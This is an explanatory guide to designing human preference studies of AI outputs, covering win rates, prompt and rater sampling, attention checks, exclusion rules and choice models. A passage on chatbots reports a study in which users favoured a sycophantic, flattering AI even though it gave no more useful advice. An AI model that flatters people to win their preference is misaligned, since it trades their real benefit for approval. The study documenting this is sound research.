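# Designing studies of human preference for AI outputs

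## What a preference study measures

In a preference study, people judge the outputs of AI systems, which may be texts, images, speech, music or designs, and say which they prefer or how good each one is. Developers run these studies to decide whether a new system improves on an old one, and they often use the recorded judgments to train further models. Researchers designing a study choose the prompts, the participants, the question to ask and the number of judgments to collect, and these choices limit what the final percentage can mean.

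### Why ask people

A computer can mark some AI outputs right or wrong, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. But many different pictures would satisfy a request for a heron in a flooded car park, and the person who asked may like one and dislike another for reasons nobody wrote down. The same is true of a letter of condolence or a synthetic voice.

Automatic metrics, which compute a quality score without human raters, cost far less than people, but their scores can differ greatly from human choices. *MIBE* (2026), a benchmark for generated images in which several given subjects interact, compared standard metrics with people's judgments. On the benchmark's unseen test data, PickScore and HPS v2.1, two models trained on human feedback about generated images, agreed with people 48.6% and 52.0% of the time, which is close to chance. PSNR, a measure of pixel-level similarity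 to a reference image, agreed 39.9% of the time. Metrics do better on narrow questions. Where the images involved particular human faces, a face-matching measure agreed with people 87.2% of the time, though it cannot assess animals, objects or how the subjects interact.

Large AI models that can look at images are stronger judges but still have weaknesses. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), such models did about as well as people at giving overall ratings but far worse at spotting incorrect anatomy, a gap that the overall ratings did not reveal. Developers still need human judgments to check whether a metric works.

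### From psychophysics to preference

The basic procedure predates AI and comes from psychophysics, the measurement of how physical stimuli relate to perception, which Gustav Theodor Fechner set out in an 1860 book. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how faint a light someone can see. Asking "Do you see it?" measures caution as well as eyesight, because a cautious person may truthfully answer no to every faint light. So the experimenter shows the light at random in the top or bottom half of a display and makes the person say which half, without allowing "I don't know" as an answer. Someone who sees nothing will be right about half the time. Someone who is reliably right more often has detected something, even if they believe they saw nothing.

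Fechner also studied what people like by asking observers to choose the most pleasing of ten rectangles. They favoured the one with the proportions of the golden ratio, but later researchers criticised this result on methodological grounds, as *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* recounts. A commented translation, *Fechner (1866): The Aesthetic Association Principle*, counts this "method of choice" among the elements his aesthetics took from psychophysics, but treats his aesthetics as a research programme in its own right.

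Detection tasks and preference tasks look almost the same to the participant. In *Beauty and the beholder*, Spehar, Wong and colleagues (2015) gave both to the same 22 students, using random grey textures that ranged from fine grain to soft blotches. In the detection task, a texture appeared in one of two 400-millisecond intervals, and the student said which. A computer adjusted the contrast from trial to trial to find the level at which the student was right 80% of the time. In the preference task, two textures appeared side by side, and the student pressed a key for the one they preferred. The researchers paired each texture with every other in its set and showed it equally often on the left and on the right.

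The experimenters knew which interval held the texture, so they could count errors in the detection task and calculate a threshold. In the preference task, they could measure only the proportion of times students chose each texture when it appeared. Both measures were highest for intermediate textures, but the peaks differed somewhat, and the correlation across twelve textures was a moderate 0.55, just short of conventional statistical significance.

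A preference task has no right answer, so a result of 50% does not show that participants couldn't tell the outputs apart, as it would in a detection task. It may mean that they were indifferent, or that half of them strongly liked what the other half disliked.

### One screen of a study

An invented example will help define the terms. The makers of an image generator have an old version, A, and a new version, B, and hope people will choose B 55% of the time. They write 40 prompts and recruit 30 people, each of whom judges all 40. One screen shows the prompt "a heron standing in a flooded car park at dusk" above two images, one from each version, placed side by side in random order. The person clicks the image they prefer, and the next screen appears.

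That screen, with its one judgment, is a trial. The person is a rater, a word that covers crowd workers, ordinary users and experts alike. Since the rater has to pick one of the images, the trial is a forced choice, and with two images its full name is two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. Thirty raters with 40 trials each give 1,200 judgments. If 660 of them go to B, then B's win rate, the share of choices in which raters prefer its output, is 55%. The preference margin, written δ, is the win rate minus one half, here 0.05. (In a study that allows ties, the win rate also depends on how the researchers count them, so they have to state the rule.)

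An alternative to forced choice is a rating design, in which people score every image on a scale, whether it appears alone or beside others. On a five-point quality scale, the average is called the mean opinion score (MOS). Ratings can show that two images are both very bad, whereas a forced choice still produces a winner.

*FOCUS* (2025), which proposes a way to make image generators handle prompts with several subjects, includes a real study with a similar design. Fifty participants each completed 40 side-by-side trials, for 2,000 judgments. The instruction began "Which image renders all subjects of the prompt correctly?", and participants were to fall back on visual preference if both images did equally well. That wording suits the method's purpose, but it makes it impossible to tell from a click alone whether the participant was judging accuracy or taste. A win rate from this study would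 therefore measure something different from a win rate from the heron screen.

Raters can disagree because they interpret a single word differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the human feedback used to train language models, gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently, so their disagreement looks like a difference in taste when they have actually answered different questions.

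### Telling apart, preferring and benefiting

The makers of system B might want to know whether people can tell its outputs from system A's, which outputs people prefer, or which serve them better. Only the question about preference has no right answer. Answering one question does not answer the others, and in medical advice the results for all three have diverged.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions that people had put to doctors on an online health platform and had GPT-3, an early large language model, answer them too. Four physicians marked the AI answers for accuracy, and the researchers sorted these into a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy set. They then put the answers to separate groups of lay people:

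| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who guessed the source correctly | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Mean trust, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Raters who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |

Participants could not tell whether an answer came from the AI or a doctor, and they rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and said they were about as willing to follow them. Someone who acted on the inaccurate answers would have been worse served than the ratings suggest. This is indirect evidence about preference, because participants rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, and only imagined themselves as patients. The researchers inferred benefit from physicians' evaluations of the answers and did not observe anyone's health. GPT-3's error rate does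 not show how often current models make errors, but the difference between liking an answer and being well served by it does not depend on that rate.

Guessing the source is a narrower task than telling two outputs apart. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, 275 people read one health summary by an AI and one by a human. Only 53.8% correctly picked out the AI's, yet 70.9% said they would rather receive it. Had the two texts seemed alike, preferences should have split about evenly. The readers evidently noticed a difference, and it did not tell them who the author was. (With only one pair of summaries, the result may owe a good deal to those particular texts.)

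People can also prefer an AI answer without finding it the more human-like. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI answers with real ones from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. Annotators judged the AI answer more human-like in 6.7% of 134 pairs and preferred it in 60.4%. They gave both judgments in the same interface, so thinking about authorship may have influenced their preferences, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Asking a separate group for each judgment, as Shekar and colleagues did, avoids that problem.

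Raters can almost certainly tell the heron images apart, since two generators rarely draw the same bird. Whether raters can tell outputs apart matters more when the outputs are nearly identical, as with compressed audio or a lightly retouched photograph. If position and order are balanced, a win rate reliably different from 50% shows that raters noticed a difference, but a win rate of 50% doesn't establish whether they did.

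Measuring benefit usually requires a task with a known answer. In radiology, for example, AI can remove grainy noise from CT scans, and radiologists like the cleaner images. Bertl, Hahne and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction on Tumor Visibility and Diagnostic Confidence*, ran blinded surveys in which between 20 and 24 radiologists favoured AI-reconstructed images. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, counted lesions instead. Two radiologists searched scans of 44 cancer patients, and a third used each patient's earlier and later scans to establish which lesions were really there.

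The AI method cut noise by 40% compared with the older one. At the standard radiation dose, the readers found 289 of 348 lesions with each method. For lesions up to 10 millimetres across, detection was 54.9% with AI denoising at roughly half the dose, compared with 79.4% with the older method at full dose. These were separate studies with different patients, so they do not show that the same radiologists preferred images that were no more useful to them. Still, a hospital that judged the images by appearance alone could conclude that lowering the dose was safe.

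With chatbots, the gap between preference and benefit can be subtler. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

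### What a 55% win rate can mean

Suppose B wins 55% of the 1,200 judgments. Even if the sample is large enough to rule out luck, the makers do not know whether everyone leans slightly towards B or whether two groups with opposite tastes nearly cancel out.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated judges, uses p_h(x) for the probability that rater h chooses B on prompt x. The population's preference on that prompt is the average of p_h(x) over all raters. This average is 0.55 if every rater chooses B with probability 0.55, but also if 55% of raters always choose B and the other 45% never do.

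If each rater answers once, data from the two populations have the same distribution. In both, every answer is an independent draw with a 55% chance of being B, and the variance of the estimated win rate from m raters is 0.55 × 0.45 / m. No analysis can tell the populations apart without further assumptions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a similar fact in a proof, that user types with opposed tastes can generate the same pairwise data as indifferent users.

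In the running example each rater judges 40 prompts, which helps. Four simplified populations all give B a win rate of 55%:

| Population | B's wins per rater, out of 40 | B's wins per prompt, out of 30 | Same choice if the same pair returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lean: every rater picks B with probability 0.55 | mostly 16 to 28 | mostly 11 to 22 | about half the time |
| Two camps: 55% of raters always pick B, the rest always A | 40 or 0 | 16 or 17 | always |
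| Prompts decide: everyone prefers B on 22 prompts and A on 18 | 22 | 30 or 0 | always |
| Private favourites: raters have a firm favourite in each pair, with no pattern across people or prompts | mostly 16 to 28 | mostly 11 to 22 | always |

Totals for each rater would show the two camps, and totals for each prompt would show that B is better at some subjects and worse at others. Neither set of totals would distinguish a slight lean from private favourites. To distinguish them, the study has to show raters some of the same pairs again, preferably in a later session when they have forgotten their earlier answers. Five repeated pairs per rater would add 150 trials to the 1,200. Real raters will be some mixture of these types, so the patterns will be less clear.

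The makers should care which population they have. If everyone leans slightly towards B, the makers can replace A with B and few users will mind. If users fall into two camps, the same replacement gives 45% of them images they like less, so it would be better to keep both generators and let people choose.

Opposed tastes seem to be common in judgments of chatbots. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed more than 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote. They fitted a choice model, similar to the Bradley–Terry model but more elaborate, in which each user has their own taste for features such as tables and emoji. On the model's log-odds scale, the taste for a table has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.78 across users. For a user with average tastes,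 an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 1/(1 + e^−0.16) = 54% of the time. But 42% of a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation lies below zero, so an estimated 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. An estimated 46% dislike emoji.

The 42% depends on the assumption that tastes follow a bell curve, whose width the researchers inferred from how choices varied across pairs of answers. They could not observe whether one person's taste stayed the same, because each prompt on Arena gets one vote and the analysis treats votes as independent. As they note, some of the width may come from the same user wanting different things on different occasions. Repeated judgments from known raters would have measured this directly.

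Pooled results can also hide disagreement between kinds of rater. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd judgments of language models and found that the two majorities picked opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, though with so few models there was little room for the rankings to differ. A developer who wanted only the ranking could have used either group, but one training a model on the individual choices would have got different data from each.

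Repeated pairs can also reveal that a rater had no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people gave an opinion when asked and a different one months later. In two datasets of human feedback on AI, they found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Judgments of harm are contested and value-laden, and the researchers expect steadier answers where one output is clearly better. A generator with a target win rate of 55% is not clearly better, so some of its 1,200 judgments may well come from raters who would choose the other heron on another day.

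## Choosing the prompts, the outputs and the raters

A win rate depends on the prompts, outputs and people that produced it, so the makers of generator B should write down their claim before they make any images. "B is better than A" is too vague to test. They could instead claim, "When people who already use image generators type requests like those in our logs, and each version makes one image at its default settings, they prefer B's image at least 55% of the time." This specifies the systems, prompts, raters and criterion, and changing any of them can change the winner.

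*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers to check that a study's test matches its claim. If a synthetic voice is meant for language learners, language learners should judge it. If researchers say they have improved the pronunciation of certain words, the test sentences must contain those words.

### One set of images, several winners

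Suppose a third generator, C, also draws the heron. A's picture could pass for a photograph, but the car park is dry. B's has the heron, the cars and the flood, but the feathers look like plastic. C's is a moody watercolour with no cars. Raters could well call A's picture the most realistic and B's the closest to the prompt, and still like C's best.

Which of two generators raters prefer can depend on both the question and the prompts. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which crowd workers scored images from four early generators from 1 to 5 on realism and on match with the prompt. For 1,000 captions of everyday photographs, GLIDE beat LAFITE on realism by 2.56 to 1.77 but lost on prompt match by 2.96 to 3.73. Stable Diffusion beat them both on both criteria. On two sets of prompts written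 to test generators, GLIDE still led LAFITE on realism, but the difference in prompt match was no longer statistically significant.

The margin of preference can vary widely between criteria even when the winner stays the same. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chatbot answers with small interactive web pages that an AI system built for each request. The web pages beat text from GPT-4o by 80% to 13% on visual appeal but only 54% to 41% on efficiency, with ties making up the rest.

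Researchers can narrow a question by telling raters what to leave out. *TRIG* (2026) asks which image has the more realistic surface texture, such as fur or foliage, not which is sharper. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) gives raters a checklist of what the prompt requires and tells them to ignore style. But raters may still be swayed by a beautiful image. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) therefore adds a separate question about quality, so that raters can record it there instead of in their answer about the prompt.

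B's makers care about overall preference, so they should ask raters about it directly. If they also want to know about realism and prompt match, they can ask other raters, which avoids the risk Zhang and colleagues acknowledged when they asked for two judgments on one screen.

### Sampling the prompts

The simplest way to represent users is to draw prompts at random from what they type, after removing private details. A random draw may contain few rare but important requests, such as those for legible text or crowded scenes. A curated set can cover these evenly, but the overall win rate then depends on the curators' mix of prompts. Suppose model B wins 65% of comparisons with model A on animals and 45% on street scenes. With 20 prompts of each kind, its overall win rate is 55%. If only a quarter of users' requests are for animals and the rest are for street scenes, its win rate weighted by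 use is 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 45% = 50%, and B has no advantage. Researchers can still use the balanced set if they report each kind of prompt separately and weight the total by real use.

Raters' preferences can vary widely between kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues had an AI model write 100 requests, split evenly across ten subjects and between short and detailed requests. Raters preferred the interactive pages in 93.8% of comparisons in data analysis and 50.0% in advanced AI and machine learning. *ATune* (2026), a study of automatic photo retouching, drew photographs at random from three test sets. Overall, ATune's edits received 50.5% of votes against those of Claude Opus 5, an AI model, but Claude's edits led on one collection of photographs and ATune's on another.

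Prompts written by a system's developers can also bias a study, because the developers know what their system does well. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists such prompts and hand-picked outputs as sources of selection bias, and recommends that researchers state how they chose both.

### Sampling the outputs

An image generator typically starts from random noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed, so changing the seed produces a different image of the heron. If B's makers generate several images and enter the best, B can win without being a better system.

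Suppose A and B are the same generator under two names, and the makers enter A's first image and the best of k images from B. Each of the k + 1 images is equally likely to be the best, and only one is A's, so B wins with probability k/(k + 1) if the makers and the raters agree on which images are best. B would win 67% of the time with the better of two images and 80% with the best of four. Differences in taste would shrink this advantage, but it could still exceed the five-point margin the makers are looking for. They should fix the seeds in advance, run each prompt once and show every output, including the failures.

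Giving both systems the same seed sometimes makes a comparison more precise. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) tested a method for improving images from generators that turn noise into a picture in a few steps. For each of three generators, 33 people saw 25 randomly sampled pairs of images, and both images in a pair started from the same noise. On average, people chose the new method's image in 61% to 65% of pairs. The shared seed works here because the same generator made both images, whereas two unrelated generators would turn the same seed into unrelated pictures. Cisneros-Velarde left out a fourth generator, Stable Diffusion, after finding it hard to see a clear difference in quality between its images, so the percentages cover only the generators on which the improvement was easiest to see.

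Settings can also favour one side. In Chen and colleagues' study, the system that built interactive pages made several candidates, had an AI model score them and reworked the best one for up to five rounds. The ordinary chatbots answered without these steps. The researchers also removed interactive elements from the 26% of Claude 3.7's answers that contained them. The new system's 84% win rate against Claude therefore compares a whole pipeline, including repeated attempts, with a chatbot restricted to text. In a fairer comparison, Claude was explicitly asked to build an interface, and the new system still won 75% to 17%. B's makers should give both versions the same number of attempts or state the difference in the claim.

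They also have to decide how many images to make for each prompt. With one image per version, all 30 raters see the same 40 pairs, so a single heron that happened to come out well affects 30 judgments. If each version makes five images per prompt and the software samples one from each version for every rater, the 1,200 judgments cover a much wider range of the generators' outputs. *TRIG* similarly samples its images again for each trial. The drawback is that fewer raters see the same pair, which makes it harder to separate differences in taste from differences between images. Even many outputs from one model may be too narrow a sample to support a claim about a training method. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026), a study of AI-composed music, took its excerpts from ten training runs.

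### What researchers report

Readers can detect hand-picking or unequal settings only if researchers describe what they did. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen had no human evaluation. Of the 20 that had one, 18 gave the number of images, but only four reported how many ratings each image received. None reported how well the raters agreed, and most omitted what raters were paid and what was required to take part.

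Otani and colleagues proposed a standard protocol in response. Crowd workers who meet stated requirements score one image at a time for realism and for how well it matches the prompt, using five-point scales with every point described in words. Researchers using the protocol then report the pay, the number of ratings, the agreement between raters and the design of the screen. Otani and colleagues released their interface, their individual ratings and a reporting template.

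A year later, research on generated video had much the same gaps. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 89 papers and found that 44 relied on automatic metrics alone. Only nine gave details of the screen that raters saw, and none shared its code.

Papers on generated text often omit details that a reader would need to repeat the study. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 such details. Even counting brief mentions, more than half the papers covered seven or fewer. The number of raters appeared in 77% of papers, agreement between raters in 46%, pay in 29% and any filtering of the data in 6%. None of the research teams had calculated in advance how many judgments they needed.

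The difference between the 46% and Otani and colleagues' zero is not clear evidence of progress, because the surveys cover different fields and language researchers had been discussing human evaluation for longer. Some recent image studies report a great deal. *ATune* gives the number of raters (157), answers (9,253) and pairs (1,837), the exact question and the treatment of ties. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) shows its rating screen and measures agreement separately for each criterion. These are individual papers, though, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 survey on newer work.

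### Choosing the raters

Developers make poor raters of their own systems. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls them biased listeners. A developer who has worked on B for a year may recognise its style even without a label. Yet Mei and colleagues found that 13% of the papers that gave some information about their raters had used their own authors as raters.

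Crowd workers are quick to recruit, but the usual entry rules make them unrepresentative of the general public. Chen and colleagues' 428 raters were native English speakers in the United States with a degree, a job, regular experience of chatbots and more than 1,000 earlier tasks each. Such people may follow instructions well, but the win rate from their ratings may not apply to teenagers or to people who have never used a chatbot. If the claim is about B's existing users, the makers should invite a random sample of them.

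Expert raters suit claims that take skill to judge. *UI-Bench* (2025), which compares tools that design websites and apps, uses professional designers and warns that in public voting an early vote can sway later ones. That is a good reason to hide other people's votes, but not a reason to avoid crowd workers who judge alone. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 131 lay readers as well as 28 expert writers, because expert writers do not represent the people who buy books.

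Experts and crowd workers can prefer the same output by different margins. In *PrefGen* (2025), a study of images tailored to a person's taste, both groups preferred the new method, but the crowd did so by wider margins, including 97.33% against one rival. The paper attributes this to crowd workers relying more on obvious cues such as colour and judging on first impressions. That is plausible, but the two groups took part in separate studies of different sizes, so there could be other explanations. The groups' opposite verdicts in *Whose Gold?* are a more direct sign that they can want different things.

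When a study has both kinds of rater, it is safest to plan for both and report their results separately. *Beyond File-Level Splits* divided its 80 listeners equally by musical background and collected five ratings of each excerpt from each half. In *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), crowd workers first compared AI-made lessons in pairs, and ten educators then ranked the finalists. This saves the educators' time, but they never see lessons that only they would have liked.

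Training can help raters from different groups agree. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that people recruited by a laboratory agreed with crowd workers once they had received detailed guidelines and examples. Before training, the laboratory recruits had often misread the criteria. Training therefore improves ratings of a criterion such as smooth motion, but when a study measures personal preference, it may just teach raters the researchers' taste.

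### Checking that raters can and do pay attention

Entry requirements for raters can greatly change the results on their own. Otani and colleagues had four groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, score the same 100 generated images and 100 real photographs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

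| Entry requirement, besides being an adult | Agreement on realism | Median seconds per task | Realism of generated images | Realism of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record of approved work | 0.11 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, plus an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, plus a short skills test | 0.37 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| The site's own "Masters" status | 0.53 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

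The raters recruited under the least strict rules worked fastest and saw the smallest difference between generated and real images. Stricter rules left fewer people to recruit, and the skills test in particular slowed data collection.

A rater in the heron study should first read short instructions and answer a question about them. *AudioCALM* (2026), a study of generated sound, admitted only listeners who passed three tone-detection trials and correctly answered a question about the instructions. The rater should then do a few practice trials with images that do not appear in the study. *RAISE* (2025), a study of image realism, used five practice images ranging from bad to excellent. It also split the work into two sessions of 150 images, each lasting under half an hour, which limits fatigue.

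Some researchers also compare a candidate's answers with a key. *KnowVis* (2026) trains its raters, tests them against reference answers and then has three of them score each image without seeing one another's scores. A key makes sense for visible faults, but if it contains the researchers' opinion of what is beautiful, the test selects people who share that opinion. The entry test in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, avoids most of this problem by asking candidates to tell a clean recording from a clearly degraded one.

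A few trials with known answers, called gold questions or attention checks, can reveal inattention during the study. One heron trial might replace an image with grey static, and another might tell raters to click on the left. The makers can mix their repeated pairs in with these. *Beyond File-Level Splits* repeated two groups of clips for each listener without telling them, and left the 800 repeat ratings out of the main results so that those clips did not count twice.

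Rushing by raters is easier to prevent than to detect. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* hides the answer buttons until the image has been on screen for a short time. A flat fee for a long task rewards speed. *SLVMEval* (2026), a study of long videos, instead based its fee for each pair on the time needed to watch both videos. *AudioCALM* aimed to pay $15 an hour and paid about $16.40 an hour at the median completion time of 22 minutes.

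### Raters who ask an AI

A rater can pass the question to a chatbot, in which case the study records the chatbot's preference instead of the rater's. The best direct evidence suggests that this is rare on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 pieces of work they had submitted up to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of these, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted work. The true share could be higher, because the histories omit other chatbots, which most of the workers also used. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate.

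In a survey with written answers in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) suspected AI help from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They relied on signs such as pasted text and had no confirmed cases to check against. Even so, a developer reusing Otani and colleagues' protocol, which ran on Mechanical Turk, should seriously consider another platform.

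Ordinary attention checks do little to screen out AI agents, since a chatbot can follow an instruction to click on the left. Video checks may be harder for them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed a video check. Agents are improving quickly, so these checks need retesting before each study.

Clicks provide less evidence of AI use than written answers do. About half the AI-assisted work that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector examines only free text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked readers to explain their choices, flagged explanations that were generic or contradicted the choice, and excluded people whose explanations came from an AI. In the heron study, asking for a written reason on three or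 four trials would provide some of that evidence without making every trial laborious. The makers could also record pasting and switching between browser tabs, provided they tell the raters.

### Fixing the exclusions in advance

Researchers should set exclusion rules before they see the results, because afterwards they can nearly always find a reason to drop some raters, and that reason may happen to favour their system. The rules should cover what counts as an incomplete session, how many failed checks disqualify a rater, what completion time is too short, how to treat duplicate accounts and evidence of AI use, and whether to recruit replacements. *Beyond File-Level Splits* recruited 97 listeners, removed 13 who did not finish and four who failed at least two attention checks, and kept 80. *Polyphonia* (2026), a study of AI music editing, went from 50 participants to 37 by removing those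 who failed checks or whose times deviated significantly from an expected 25 minutes. Because these exclusions removed about a quarter of the sample, the cutoff for a significant deviation should be given as a number.

An exclusion rule must not depend on which system a rater prefers, even indirectly. Suppose a share w of raters always choose B and the rest always choose A. If a check keeps a share k_B of B's supporters and k_A of A's, the win rate among those who remain is

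w·k_B / (w·k_B + (1 − w)·k_A).

Suppose the makers' gold question is a pair in which they consider the sharper image obviously better, and B's supporters are the people who like sharp images. If 90% of B's supporters pass but only 60% of A's do, a true win rate of 55% for B becomes 0.495/(0.495 + 0.27) = 65%. The rate rises because the check removed careful raters who like soft pictures.

Published rules sometimes come close to this. *MusicEval* (2025) mixed human-made music into its test and discarded the scores of any rater who gave one of those clips less than 3 out of 5. That may exclude a bored professional, but it also excludes one who dislikes the clip. *TTS-Guard* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, dropped listeners whose scores on hidden reference clips differed from the panel's average by more than 1.5 points. It dropped two of its 24 recruits for that reason and two for failing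 attention checks. If the reference clips have obvious faults, a large deviation suggests that the listener misunderstood, but the same rule applied to ordinary clips would remove people for holding a minority view.

Inconsistent answers are also a doubtful reason to exclude a rater. If half the raters have no preference and choose at random, 30% always choose B and 20% always choose A, B wins 55% of the comparisons. If the researchers then show five pairs twice and drop everyone who changes an answer, only one in 32 of the indifferent raters remains, and B's win rate rises to about 60%. The indifferent raters answered honestly, so it is better to keep them, report consistency separately and publish the result with and without the planned exclusions.

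Software can enforce part of the plan. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) describes a free platform that research groups run on their own servers. It screens participants, inserts attention checks and flags sessions that are implausibly fast, repeat the same score or come from a returning participant. For sound and video, it also records how much of each clip a person played. Once collection begins, the platform locks the study's structure. Researchers still choose whether to exclude flagged sessions from the exported data, so they need to write down that rule themselves.

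### What to test in a pilot

A pilot is a small trial run that tests the procedure before the real study. It should test the wording of the questions first. Otani and colleagues tried a general version of their questions, with labels such as "Good", and a specific one, with labels such as "Has a few minor discrepancies". With the specific version, agreement between raters rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on prompt match and from 0.18 to 0.39 on realism. But the realism question had also changed, from one about the quality of the image to one about whether it looked like a real photograph. Agreement can improve because a question is clearer or because it is a different question, so researchers should also ask pilot raters what they thought they were judging.

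Raters may need more than one round of training. In *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 annotators practised on batches of 30 to 50 videos and received feedback before the main annotation began.

The pilot should also use the same kind of people as the study. Xu and Malkin first tested their survey in person on 88 student volunteers and found that the students did not behave like online workers, who often visited other websites during the survey.

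The makers can estimate their budget by timing a pilot. If a heron trial takes 15 seconds, 40 trials take ten minutes, and instructions and practice might add five. At $16 an hour, each rater should receive $4, which comes to $120 for 30 raters before the platform's fees. The makers should also use the pilot to find and replace any attention check that careful people often fail.

The researchers should keep the pilot answers out of the final data and should not use the pilot to choose prompts. If they drop the prompts on which B did badly, the 55% they report will apply only to requests they already knew B handled well.

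## Forced-choice designs and the treatment of ties

The heron screen requires every rater to pick A or B. Its designers could instead allow a tie, ask how much better the winner is, or show several images at once. All these formats compare outputs with one another, but they differ in how much information each trial yields and how much work the rater must do.

### Comparative formats

| Format | What one trial yields | Main cost |
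|---|---|---|
| Strict two-way choice | One winner | Strong and faint preferences look the same |
| Choice with a tie option | A winner or a tie | Raters differ in how readily they call a tie |
| Graded preference | A winner and a strength | Raters differ in what they mean by "much better" |
| Choice against a fixed reference | A winner, with the same opponent for every system | Little information if the reference is far better or worse |
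| Best of four | One winner over three others | More to inspect, and no order among the losers |
| Full ranking of four | An order for all six pairs | The slowest trial, and the six results are not independent |

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of automated judges, uses five graded labels, from "significantly better" for one answer, through "slightly better" and a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. Averaging such grades can produce a different winner from counting choices. Suppose researchers score a slight preference as 1 and a strong one as 2. If 55 of 100 raters slightly prefer B and 45 strongly prefer A, B wins 55% of choices, but the average grade favours A by 0.35 points. A's supporters may care more, or they may just use stronger words, so the researchers should decide in advance whether the win rate or the average grade is the main result.

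Showing more images per question reduces the number of questions needed. Rahman (2022), in *How can crowdsourced workers effectively rate artwork images*, showed people 256 generated landscapes in either 128 pairs or 64 groups of four, and asked them to choose the most pleasing image in each. Regrouping the images significantly changed the results from pairs but not those from groups of four. Participants still preferred pairs and found them less tiring. The four surveys had only 16 to 37 usable participants each, and Rahman counted how often people chose each generator without adjusting for the generators it was compared with. A statistical model that made this adjustment might have removed some of the instability.

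Rankings can also help separate groups of raters with different tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that separating them requires rankings of three or more outputs when group membership is unknown.

### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores requires an explanation of why a person might choose A's heron today and B's tomorrow. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that an object's perceived quality varies from one occasion to the next, and that the rater picks whichever object seems better at that moment.

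In the simplest version of the model, impressions of A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean q_A and standard deviation σ. Impressions of B have mean q_B and the same standard deviation, and the two fluctuate independently. The difference between them is then also normal, with mean q_B − q_A and standard deviation σ√2. B wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(B beats A) = Φ((q_B − q_A) / (σ√2)),

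where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Taking σ as the unit and solving for the distance gives q_B − q_A = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P). For a 55% win rate, the distance is 1.414 × 0.126 = 0.18. B's average impression is less than a fifth of a standard deviation above A's, and the two bell curves overlap almost completely.

Thurstone derived the law of comparative judgment for one person judging the same pair many times. He thought it safe to extend the law to a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Raters who fall into two camps with opposite tastes would be split in this way.

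The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Each system has a score s, and

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A))).

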